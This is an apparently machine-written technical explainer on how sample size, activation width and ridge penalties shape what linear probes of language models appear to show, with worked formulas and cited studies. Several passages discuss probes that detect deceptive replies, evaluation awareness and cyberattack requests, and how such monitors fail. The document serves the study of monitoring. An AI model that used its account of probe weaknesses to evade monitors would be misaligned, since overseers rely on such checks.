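# How sample size, dimensionality and regularisation shape what probes of language models appear to show

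## What a probe is and which choices affect its accuracy

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they contain information about some property. With language models, the property may be whether a sentence is grammatical. In AI safety, it is more often whether a statement is true, whether a reply is deceptive or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Because the model stays fixed while the probe trains, high accuracy seems to reveal something about the model, but it also depends on the number of labelled examples, the number of dimensions in each activation, and how strongly regularisation limits the size of the probe's weights.

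The term "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared these classifiers to thermometers at different places. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error on validation images fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Alain and Bengio also warned that a probe with too many features may overfit, which would make its measurements meaningless. Some of their layers had a few million features. Language model activations have far fewer, but the labelled datasets are usually far smaller too, so overfitting is still possible.

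### Activations and their size

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector of d numbers, called its activation. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it received. Saurez, Lee and Har (*Why Linear Interpretability Works*, 2026) write this as r⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = r⁽ˡ⁾ + Δ⁽ˡ⁾, where r⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector at layer l and Δ⁽ˡ⁾ is what the layer adds. The vector therefore has d numbers at every layer, so the same kind of probe fits at any depth.

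Typical values of d run from about 2,000 to 8,000. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 4,096 for Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, 8,192 for the 70-billion model and 16,384 for the 405-billion model. Values range from 2,048 to 6,656 among the newer open-weight models in *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026). Parameter count is a poor guide to d. A model with 117 billion parameters has 2,880 dimensions, fewer than one with 9 billion parameters.

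The number of labelled training examples, n, is usually a few hundred to a few thousand. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, one of the broader comparisons of probing methods, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on at most 1,024 examples from each of 113 datasets. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, that is at most one example for every four dimensions. Some training sets are larger, but *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an n close to or below d as common in probing.

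### From labelled text to a test score

Building a probe starts with writing or collecting labelled texts. Many studies use contrast pairs, which are two inputs with mostly the same content but opposite labels. This step sets the sample size, n, but pairing complicates the count because two nearly identical prompts are not independent examples. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of how a model represents immediate and long-term options, reports its choices in unusual detail. It used 600 prompts and put 80 per cent of the pairs into training, which leaves about 480 prompts for 2,560 dimensions, or fewer examples if each pair counts once.

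To collect activations, researchers run the model on every input and store the vectors. In the temporal study, this gave an array of 600 prompts by 36 layers by 2,560 dimensions. Researchers must also choose which token's activations to use. Kantamneni and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, use the last token because it can carry information about everything before it. Others average over all tokens. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used the full stop at the end of each statement. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word instead, the main directions of variation sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

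The choice of probe input sets the number of dimensions, d, which need not equal the model's width. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses either one layer or all layers joined end to end. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama with 32 layers, joining them raises d from 4,096 to about 131,000 without changing the sample size, n.

*Rescaling.* Some dimensions vary far more than others. Most pipelines therefore standardise each dimension j, replacing the raw value hᵢⱼ of example i with

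xᵢⱼ = (hᵢⱼ − μⱼ) / sⱼ,

where μⱼ and sⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of that dimension over the training examples only. Including the test examples would let information about them leak into the fit. Rescaling matters most in combination with a penalty on large weights. A dimension with small values needs a large weight to have any effect, so without rescaling the penalty favours whichever dimensions happen to have large values.

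*Reducing the dimensions.* Some researchers next replace the d dimensions with a smaller set of combinations of them, usually through principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Kantamneni and colleagues tried up to 100 components, so their probes had at most 100 weights to fit instead of several thousand.

Researchers fit a probe at one or more layers, choose a layer and a regularisation penalty, and test the result on examples they did not use to make either choice. Gao and colleagues put 64 per cent of each dataset into training, 16 per cent into a validation set for making these choices and 20 per cent into the test set. There can be many probes to choose from. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which studies whether models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use, has 480 probes, one for each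 combination of six training datasets and 80 model layers.

### Three kinds of probe

Logistic regression is the usual default. It gives each activation x a score w·x + b, where w is a vector of d weights and b a constant, and turns the score into a probability with the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, fitting means finding the w and b that minimise

L(w, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

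The sum measures error. An example with a score of 3 on the correct side adds about 0.05 to it, and the same score on the wrong side adds about 3.05. The last term is the ridge penalty, which grows with the squared length of w. In the formula, n is the number of terms in the sum, d is the number of weights that can be adjusted to reduce it, and λ sets how heavily large weights are penalised. If some hyperplane separates the training examples without error and λ = 0, the loss has no minimum, because scaling up w keeps lowering it towards zero.

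Papers use different notation for the penalty, which can mislead readers. Common software takes C instead of λ, with λ = 1/(Cn) in the formula above, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. The usual default, C = 1, gives λ = 1/n, which is weak. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which has 64,000 training examples in its hardest case, the similar-looking setting C = 1/n lowered one layer's accuracy from 0.978 to 0.418. Under the usual convention, that setting means λ = 1, a penalty 64,000 times stronger than the default. A reader who saw only the lower figure might conclude that the layer carried little of the information.

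The difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation. Its direction is the mean activation of one class minus the mean of the other, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and its score is θ·x. It has no λ, but the precision of the two estimated means still depends on n. Marks and Tegmark explain why it can differ from logistic regression even on clean data. Suppose that truth lies along one direction, and that an unrelated feature that also varies across the dataset lies along another, not quite at right angles to the first. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the unrelated feature because this separates the classes better, while the difference of means stays on the truth direction. For test data of the same kind as the training data, they also offer a corrected version that multiplies θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which tilts it in much the same way as logistic regression. The correction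 needs a lot of data, because at d = 4,096 the covariance matrix has 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than dimensions the sample covariance matrix has no inverse.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe is a small neural network with one or more layers of nonlinear units between the activation and the score. Kantamneni and colleagues tried one to three such layers of 16 to 64 units. With 64 units on 4,096 dimensions, the first layer alone has about 262,000 weights, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe. This gives the MLP probe more capacity to memorise, which researchers check using control tasks with random labels. The extra capacity often improves results only slightly. It raised the average AUROC (a measure explained below) by 0.037 in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of truth probes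 on medical questions, and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point at the layers of interest in *Refit the Probe*.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Held-out accuracy is the share of correct classifications among examples not used to fit or choose the probe. It depends on a threshold, the score above which the probe counts an example as positive. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so it does not depend on a threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect ranking.

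AUROC and accuracy can differ. If a probe scores two deceptive replies 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones 0.6 and 0.1, it ranks three of the four deceptive-honest pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Yet a threshold of 0.5 classifies only half of the replies correctly. Anyone who uses the probe as an alarm must choose a threshold, which can't be read off from a high AUROC.

### What papers leave unstated

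If a paper says only that its probe is a logistic regression, readers don't know the penalty λ, which can change accuracy by several percentage points. Gao and colleagues compared a penalty tuned on validation data with the fixed value λ = 1/n across six models and six datasets. At the best layer, the tuned probe was on average 3.1 percentage points more accurate than the fixed-penalty probe and 4.0 points more accurate than a difference-of-means probe. On a hate-speech dataset with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the tuned probe reached 79.0 per cent, the fixed-penalty probe 72.6 per cent and the difference-of-means probe 72.9 per cent, all from the same activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists six standards for probing studies, including control tasks and stability across data splits, but none of them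 covers n, d or the penalty.

Published descriptions of probes also omit smaller details. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, rebuilt a probe for evaluation awareness, a model's internal sense of being tested, in 12 ways that all fitted the published description. The versions differed, for example, in which layers they used, whether the average included blank tokens, whether the code truncated long prompts, and how the prompt file marked line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance in the score, the largest single share and an order of magnitude more than the choice of model. The analysis covers four models of one family, so the exact share may differ in other families.

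In one of Noël's cases, whether a result beat chance depended on how the prompts were formatted. The published score for a small Qwen model, measured as the distance of the best layer's AUROC from 0.5, was 0.211. The released code contained two ways of formatting the prompts and no record of which one the study had used. With shuffled labels, one format produced an average score of 0.148 and the other 0.206. The published score is two standard deviations above chance under the first format but indistinguishable from chance under the second.

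### Three claims from one accuracy figure

Researchers use a probe's accuracy to support claims of different strengths. The weakest claim is that a classifier can decode the property from the activations. Held-out accuracy supports this if it clearly exceeds what chance and the fitting procedure would produce together. Even when information is decodable, later layers of the model may never use it. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent either. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output stage; the model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 per cent.

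A stronger claim is that one particular direction represents the property. Researchers need this claim to be true when they want to steer a model by adding the direction to its activations, but a probe's accuracy is weak evidence for it because many directions can classify well. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fitted a probe for deception, removed its direction from the activations and fitted another. They found about 20 usable directions in one model and nearly 100 in others. Marks and Tegmark took probes with very similar accuracy and added their directions to a model's activations on false statements. In a 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on statements about cities, the difference-of-means direction closed 77 per cent of the gap between the model's answers to false and to true statements, while the logistic regression direction closed 13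 per cent. In the 70-billion-parameter version the two were nearly equal, at 58 and 55 per cent.

The direction also depends on the wording of the training text. Noël found that two difference-of-means directions from separate halves of the same data were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. Rewording the prompts that described the situation as a test or as ordinary use lowered the similarity to 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

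The most practically important claim about a probe is that it will work as a detector on new data. An ordinary test set cannot establish this, because its examples come from the same source as the training examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and the work informed Google's use of such probes in its public models. Existing types of probe trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and the team had to change the probe design and widen the training data.

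The probe that performs better on familiar data may not do so on unfamiliar data. In the medical study, logistic regression and difference-of-means probes were trained on textbook prose, and their performance fell by about the same amount on average when the style of writing changed. On the style furthest from a textbook, the difference-of-means probe was ahead by 0.070 AUROC. The study attributes this to the ridge penalty tying logistic regression too closely to the textbook examples. That is possible, but the two probes differ in more than the penalty, and separating the causes would require testing a range of λ values on the same activations.

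## How the number of examples and dimensions determines what a probe can fit and predict

More dimensions make it easier for a probe to fit its training labels and harder for it to predict new ones. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can almost always fit its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its accuracy on new data may still be poor, and extra examples can raise that accuracy by 20 percentage points or more without any change to the language model. Both effects have exact formulas in simple cases.

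### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Labelled points are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all the points of one class on one side and all the points of the other class on the other. With two classes, there are 2ⁿ ways to label n points. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many of these labellings a hyperplane through the origin can separate:

N(n, d) = 2 · Σₖ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ (n−1 choose k).

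The count holds for points in general position, which means that no d of them lie on one hyperplane through the origin. The proof adds one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the first n points extends to the new point in at least one way, because the new point lies on one side of the separating hyperplane. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane passes exactly through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so N(n, d−1) labellings extend in both ways. Hence N(n+1, d) = N(n, d) + N(n, d−1), and the sum above solves this recurrence. For four points in a plane, it gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 separable labellings out of 16.

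If n ≤ d, the sum contains every non-zero binomial coefficient and equals 2ⁿ, so every labelling is separable. At n = 2d, exactly half of them are. In general, the separable share equals the chance that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d − 1 heads, so when d is large the share falls abruptly around n = 2d. With 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate about 98 per cent of all labellings of 8,000 points, half for 8,192 points and about 1 per cent for 8,400. A probe with a constant term has one extra dimension, which makes almost no difference at this scale.

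A researcher with 1,000 prompts and 4,096-dimensional activations could therefore label the prompts by coin toss and still find a linear probe that makes no training errors. Contrast pairs do not prevent this. A probe needs large weights to separate two nearly identical activations with opposite labels, but it can still do so unless the activations are identical.

### Separability when the labels are not random

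Cover's count treats all labellings alike. If the activations do contain the property, the true labels are easier to separate than random ones. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, calculated how much easier for logistic regression. They assume Gaussian activations and a label that is positive with probability σ(β₀ + β·x), where β is a fixed vector and γ, the standard deviation of β·x, measures the strength of the signal. As n and d grow in proportion, the data are almost certainly separable if d/n is above a threshold h and almost certainly not if it is below. For balanced classes,

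h(γ) = minₜ E[(tV − Z)₊²].

Here Z is a standard normal variable, V is another standard normal variable multiplied by the label it helps to determine, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. Without a signal, V is also standard normal and the expectation is (1 + t²)/2. This is smallest at t = 0, so h = 1/2 and the threshold is Cover's n = 2d. With a strong signal, V is nearly always positive, so a large negative t makes tV − Z negative nearly always and h approaches zero. A probe can therefore separate more examples per dimension as the signal gets stronger.

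Unequal classes have a similar effect. If 90 per cent of the examples belong to one class and there is no signal, the threshold is d/n = 0.255, or about 3.9 examples per dimension. Candès and Sur checked this with simulated datasets of 4,000 examples, which went from never separable to always separable between d/n = 0.24 and 0.28. Training sets with few positive examples, such as a handful of deceptive replies among many honest ones, are therefore especially easy to fit by chance.

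The threshold is the same for any invertible covariance matrix, because an invertible linear map turns one separating hyperplane into another. So for fitting, a dimension along which the activations hardly vary counts as much as any other. Real activations are not Gaussian, so these thresholds are only a guide. Tang and Ye (2020), in *The Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, extended the result to the wider family of elliptical distributions, which includes some with heavier tails, but warned that the formula may fail for other distributions, such as the log-normal. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) finds a similar transition at a critical n/d for data that form Gaussian clusters.

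Gao and colleagues tested whether classes were linearly separable in real activations. For six datasets and 28 layers, they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that maximises the margin between two classes, with penalties weak enough to let it fit every example where possible. It made no training errors in 152 of the 168 cases. The number of layers without errors ranged from 22 of 28 on a dataset of factual statements to all 28 on a sarcasm dataset. Some fits stopped before converging, so Gao and colleagues treat the result as a diagnostic, not a proof. But a hyperplane that makes no errors proves separability even if the fit stopped early, so unfinished fits can only have made the count of separable cases too low.

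In the same paper, the hate-speech training data were separable at 26 of the 28 layers, but the best tuned probe across six language models reached only 79 per cent on held-out posts. When n is close to or below d, perfect training accuracy is not evidence of what a model represents, because random labels would usually give the same result.

### How accuracy on new examples depends on n and d

The difference-of-means probe is simple enough that we can calculate its held-out accuracy by hand. Suppose the activations of the two classes are Gaussian, centred on μ and −μ, with variance 1 in every direction. The length ‖μ‖ is the strength of the signal. Someone who knew μ exactly could classify new examples with accuracy Φ(‖μ‖), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For ‖μ‖ = 2, this is 97.7 per cent.

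In practice, the researcher has to estimate μ from n examples, half from each class. Half the difference between the two class means gives w = μ + e, where the error e has variance 1/n in every direction. A new positive example is x = μ + z, with z standard normal noise. Its score w·x has mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖, so the probe is correct with probability Φ(w·μ/‖w‖). The error hardly changes the numerator, which stays close to ‖μ‖², because only one of the d components of e lies along μ. All d components add to the length of w, however, so ‖w‖² is about ‖μ‖² + d/n. The result is

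accuracy ≈ Φ( ‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + d/n) ).

With ‖μ‖ fixed at 2, the formula gives these accuracies:

| Dimensions (d) | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91% | 97% | 98% |
| 4,096 | 72% | 92% | 97% |
| 8,192 | 67% | 87% | 97% |

At 4,096 dimensions, adding examples raises the probe's accuracy from 72 to 97 per cent with no change in the representation. The estimation error is as large as the signal when the number of examples is d/‖μ‖², where d is the number of dimensions and ‖μ‖ is the strength of the signal. Here that is 1,024 examples, and a signal half as strong would need four times as many.

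Training accuracy is higher than accuracy on new examples because each training example contributed to w, which adds a term of about d/n to its score in favour of its own label. The training accuracy is therefore about Φ(√(‖μ‖² + d/n)), which is practically 100 per cent for 100 examples in 4,096 dimensions. Even if the activations contain no information about the label (μ = 0), a probe trained on 1,000 examples classifies about 98 per cent of them correctly, but only half of new ones. This probe only compares two averages, so even simple classifiers can have this problem.

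A different training method would not raise the 72 per cent, because 100 examples do not determine the direction of μ any more precisely. *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (2020) shows that averaging reaches the lowest possible error in this simple setting if the classes are balanced and nothing is known in advance about the direction of μ. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) also finds that averaging does better than ridge and interpolating classifiers when the noise is the same in every direction.

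A held-out accuracy of 72 per cent could therefore come from a strong signal (‖μ‖ = 2) and 100 examples, or from a weak one (‖μ‖ = 0.6) and an unlimited number. Researchers can distinguish these cases by training probes on subsets of increasing size. If accuracy is still rising at the full n, the probe has not reached the highest accuracy the representation allows.

Gao and colleagues tested whether real activations follow a Gaussian theory of this kind. In 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, they trained probes on six fractions of the data and compared the measured accuracies with predictions from a few summary statistics. The median rank correlation was 0.86, though they chose the penalty that gave the highest correlation in each case. This supports the predicted rise in accuracy with n, but not their stronger conclusion that n/d matters more than n itself, because d was fixed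 within each combination and the two models have similar widths.

Comparing probes of different sizes on the same model shows the trade-off more directly. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) trained probes on 20 models, using between 32 and a million labels. One type was a logistic regression on the last token at one layer, and the other, called CC++, reads every layer at every token. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the first has 3,584 weights and the second 100,352. When both were trained on the 32-billion-parameter version to tell true statements from false ones, CC++ did better than the last-token probe only with more than about 9,100 labels. The larger probe could draw on more information but needed more examples to use it. The two probes also combine tokens differently, so the number of weights may not be the only cause of this result.

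### When a few examples are enough

A probe trained on few examples can still be accurate. On some public safety datasets, Wu and Wei's last-token probe for the 7-billion model was already near its best AUROC with 32 labels, or one example for every 112 dimensions. The formula also gives high accuracy at this ratio if the signal is strong, about 98 per cent for 32 examples in 3,584 dimensions with ‖μ‖ = 5.

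The strong signal may not be the property of interest, though. Wu and Wei point out that in many of these public datasets, the words alone are enough to predict the label. They built six harder datasets of up to a million examples from pairs that share all their text except the part that decides the label. In one pair, one text says that a man served in the United States Army and the other says that he served in the United States Marine Corps. With 32 labels, CC++ performed near chance on these datasets for every model.

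Having few training examples normally lowers a probe's held-out accuracy, so high accuracy despite few examples is evidence of a strong signal, provided that the test set is large enough and shares no material with the training set. Low accuracy with few examples is much harder to interpret, because the property may be absent or the probe may have had too little data to find it.

### Effective dimension

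The formula overstates the problem for many real datasets because it assumes that activations vary equally in all d directions. Most of their variation usually lies along far fewer. Let vⱼ be the variance along the j-th principal direction, in units where the variance along μ is 1. The estimate w then has an error of variance vⱼ/n in that direction, and the noise in a new example has variance vⱼ. Multiplying the two gives the direction's contribution to the variance of the score, vⱼ²/n. The formula still holds if an effective dimension replaces d:

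d_eff = Σⱼ vⱼ².

If every vⱼ is 1, the effective dimension is d. If instead 50 directions, including that of μ, have variance 1 and the other 4,046 have variance 0.1, the effective dimension is 50 + 40 = 90. With ‖μ‖ = 2 and 100 examples, the accuracy is then 96 per cent, compared with 72 per cent when all 4,096 directions have variance 1.

The training data are just as easy to separate as before, because the covariance does not affect Candès and Sur's threshold. The ratio n/d therefore helps in judging whether training accuracy is informative, but it is a poor guide to held-out accuracy. A probe with 40 dimensions for every example can fit any labels and still predict well on held-out data.

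Uneven variation can also make prediction harder. In this example, adding one direction that has a variance of 100 and is unrelated to the label adds 10,000 to the effective dimension and lowers accuracy to 65 per cent. Topic or text length could plausibly produce such a direction. Standardising each dimension may not remove it, because it may be spread over thousands of coordinates. Logistic regression can learn to give it little weight if there are enough examples, but the difference-of-means probe cannot. The effective dimension therefore depends on both the type of probe and the activations, and a learning curve is usually a better check than any single estimate of it.

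### Why more examples can make a probe worse

The accuracy of the difference-of-means probe rises steadily with n, but that of an unpenalised probe can fall before it rises again. Least squares is the easiest case to calculate. It chooses the weights that bring the scores as close as possible to the labels +1 and −1, and if many weight vectors fit perfectly, the usual convention is to take the shortest. In the Gaussian model with equal variances, its accuracy for large n and d is

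accuracy ≈ Φ( r · ‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + d/n) ),

where r = √(1 − n/d) if n is less than d, and r = √(1 − d/n) if n is greater. This is the difference-of-means formula with an extra factor r, which falls to zero at n = d. With ‖μ‖ = 2 and 4,096 dimensions, accuracy is 89 per cent at 1,000 examples and 61 per cent at 4,000. At 4,096 examples, the probe is no better than guessing. It then recovers to 78 per cent at 5,000 and 93 per cent at 10,000.

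A probe is at the interpolation threshold when it can only just fit all its training labels. This happens when the number of examples n equals the number of dimensions d, so that exactly one weight vector fits every label. The training examples barely vary along some directions, so fitting the noise exactly requires huge weights along them, and these weights ruin the scores of new examples. The problem is smaller with far fewer examples, because the shortest of the many perfect fits has modest weights, and with far more, because no perfect fit exists and the noise averages out. The factor √(1 − d/n) also applies to Marks and Tegmark's covariance-corrected difference-of-means probe, which therefore needs many more examples than dimensions.

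For logistic regression, the corresponding threshold is the number of examples at which the data stop being separable. This is about two examples per dimension if there is no signal and more if there is, so a 4,096-dimensional activation needs about 8,000 examples or more to reach it. Just past the threshold, the best-fitting weights are finite but can be very large. A suitable ridge penalty removes most of the peak in the error.

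The peak can distort comparisons between models as well as between sample sizes. If three models had the same signal, ‖μ‖ = 2, and widths of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192, unpenalised least squares with 4,000 examples each would reach 91, 61 and 88 per cent accuracy. The middle model would do worst because its width is close to the number of examples, but a reader might conclude that it represents the property poorly.

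### Comparing models of different width

Probing studies often compare small models with large ones, which tend to be wider. If the extra dimensions contain only independent noise and the signal stays the same, the difference-of-means formula gives lower accuracy for the wider model. With 100 examples, accuracy falls from 91 to 72 per cent when the number of dimensions rises from 512 to 4,096. To keep it at 91 per cent, the signal, ‖μ‖, would have to rise from 2 to about 3.1. If accuracy instead rises with model size, the larger model may represent the property more strongly, concentrate irrelevant variation in fewer directions, or compute richer features that turn a complicated distinction into a linear one.

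Adding dimensions does not always change what a probe can separate. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that a linear map into a wider space leaves separability unchanged as long as it loses no information. For example, copying 512 numbers into a vector of 4,096 would not let a probe separate anything new. A probe can separate more only if the extra dimensions contain something that is not a linear function of the old ones, whether noise or a useful feature.

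In experiments, probe accuracy often rises with model width. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) trained linear probes on the last token's activations at the last layer to tell whether a prompt described a positive or a negative emotion. Accuracy on held-out prompts was clearly higher for models with more than about 2,000 dimensions than for narrower ones. But the models came from different families, so the wider ones also differed in parameter count, training data and other design choices. The paper also doesn't report the number of training prompts or the regularisation penalty, either of which could affect wide and narrow models differently. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that width made the wider models' activations easier to read.

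Comparisons within one family remove some of these differences. The Qwen2.5 models that Wu and Wei studied range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and from 896 to 8,192 dimensions. With a million labels, the AUROC of the CC++ probe for true and false statements rose from 0.82 in the smallest model to 0.94 in the largest. The probe needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance in the smallest model, but only 240 in the largest. CC++ has one weight for each dimension of each layer, so it had about 30 times as many weights in the largest model. If the signal were fixed and variation were equal in all directions, the difference-of-means formula would require about 30 times as many labels there, but the probe needed about 34 times fewer. Width alone cannot explain this, so the larger models must separate true from false statements much more clearly relative to the other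 variation in their activations.

These results also show how the choice of n can exaggerate a difference between models. Wu and Wei fitted the curve

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N),

where E is 1 − AUROC, N is the number of parameters in billions, D is the number of labels, E(N) is the error with unlimited labels and B = 3,400. At 1,000 labels, it gives an AUROC of about 0.56 for the smallest model and 0.82 for the largest, a gap of 0.26. With a million labels, the measured gap was 0.12. The curve is approximate, with a typical error of 0.03. Still, a study with 1,000 labels could easily conclude that the smallest model hardly represents truth at all, although with enough labels its probe does as well as the largest model's does with 1,000.

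Model size affects probe results more for some properties than for others. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), which covers 25 models and 67 grammatical contrasts, the share of successful probes rose from 13.4 per cent in a 14-million-parameter model to 94.0 per cent in a 14-billion-parameter one. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports almost no change in scores for whether a sentence element is singular or plural, with 0.919 at 512 dimensions and 0.926 at 768, but this task was already easy for the smaller model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether probes can recover an association given earlier in the prompt. Models with 160 and 410 million parameters ended near chance, while those with a billion or more all ended between 0.65 and 0.71, with little improvement from further increases in size.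 In Pythia, one of the families tested, the step from 410 million to 1 billion parameters doubles the width from 1,024 to 2,048 dimensions. This is consistent with a threshold near 2,000 dimensions, but the parameter count also more than doubles at that step.

The fitting procedure can reverse the apparent effect of model size on probe accuracy. On Gao and colleagues' hate-speech data, a probe with a fixed, weak penalty reached an accuracy of 71.3 per cent at the best layer of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 69.1 per cent for the 7-billion model and 68.3 per cent for the 32-billion model. When they tuned the penalty separately for each layer, accuracy rose with size, from 74.1 to 75.2 to 75.9 per cent. Accuracy fell under the fixed penalty because the weakly penalised probe was less able to find the direction among more dimensions, not because larger Qwen models represent hate speech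 less clearly. None of the other five datasets showed such a reversal.

Probing a model with random weights would help separate the effect of width from the effect of training. Researchers would keep the architecture and width, randomise the weights, and train the same probe on the same prompts, with the same n and range of penalties. The probe may well beat chance, because random layers still carry information about which words the prompt contains. They also transform that information nonlinearly, and theoretical work that Wei and colleagues cite links how well random networks separate classes to their width and the geometry of the data. If the probe did nearly as well on the random model as on the trained one, the words and the width could explain most of the result. A large gap would have to come from training. Repeating the test with random models of several widths would show the effect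 of width by itself, since none of them has learned anything.

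## How regularisation changes accuracy and the direction found

When a probe has fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit the training labels perfectly. The ridge penalty determines which one the software returns. Without a penalty, the result depends on when the optimiser stops. Changing the penalty or the stopping point can shift held-out accuracy by several percentage points and turn the probe's direction by tens of degrees, even while training error stays at zero.

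### What happens without a penalty

The unpenalised logistic loss has no minimum on separable data, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always lowers it. Doubling w and b cuts the loss of an example with a score of 3 from 0.049 to 0.0025, and doubling them again cuts it to 0.000006, but it never reaches zero. The w that the software returns therefore depends on when it stops.

The length of w makes no difference to the classifications, so the important question is which direction w takes as it grows. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, answered it for gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. After t steps,

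w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is a fixed vector and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ has the maximum-margin direction, whose hyperplane lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. As w grows, examples far from the hyperplane contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so eventually only the nearest ones affect the direction.

This happens very slowly. The distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss falls much faster, roughly as 1/t, so an optimiser that stops when the loss has nearly levelled off stops well short of the maximum margin. *Probing the Probes* (2025) fitted unpenalised logistic regression for 148 concepts, and every training set was separable. It cites the maximum-margin result,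 but that result describes the limit, and a solver with a finite tolerance stops before reaching it. Other optimisers may not approach the maximum margin at all. On a small dataset with one coordinate stretched by a factor of 20, Soudry and colleagues found that the weights learned by Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, still pointed in a different direction after two million passes through the data.

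Whether to stop training early or late depends on how noisy the labels are. When Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier, its validation loss rose from 0.52 at epoch 50 to 1.18 at epoch 4,000, while its validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. The loss rose because the growing weights made the classifier more confident in its remaining mistakes. The researchers therefore advise choosing the stopping point by validation error.

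When labels are noisy, training for too long can also increase error. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, simulated 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions. Error on new data was low after a moderate number of steps and grew once gradient descent began to fit every label. They also proved that, in a class of such problems, any classifier that fits all n of its training labels has an excess error of at least a constant divided by √(log n). Halving that bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand examples to a trillion. Many probing datasets rely on human judgements of things like hate speech or sarcasm, so their labels are probably noisy enough for this to matter.

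### From maximum margin to difference of means

A ridge penalty gives the problem a finite solution, provided that both classes are present. At that solution the gradient of the penalised loss L(w, b) is zero, which means that

λw = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ yᵢ xᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to the wrong label for example i. The direction of w is therefore a weighted sum of the training examples, and each example's weight is the probe's remaining doubt about it.

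If λ is very large, w is close to zero and pᵢ is nearly the same for every example in a class. For equal classes, every pᵢ is close to 1/2 and the sum gives w ≈ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)/(4λ), which is the difference-of-means direction. The direction is the same for unequal classes if the penalty leaves out b, because b then adjusts to the class sizes. If λ is very small and the data are separable, w is long and pᵢ is negligible except for the examples nearest the hyperplane. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, proved that the direction of w then approaches the maximum-margin direction.

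Four training points are enough to see the whole range. Let the positive examples be (1, 0) and (1, 4), and the negative ones (−1, 0) and (−1, −4). The difference of means is (2, 4), at an angle of 63° to the horizontal axis. The maximum-margin direction is horizontal. Solving the equation above for different penalties gives these directions:

| Penalty (λ) | Angle of w to the horizontal |
|---|---|
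| very large | 63° |
| 10 | 61° |
| 1 | 48° |
| 0.1 | 24° |
| 0.01 | 14° |
| close to zero | 0° |

Every one of these probes classifies all four points correctly.

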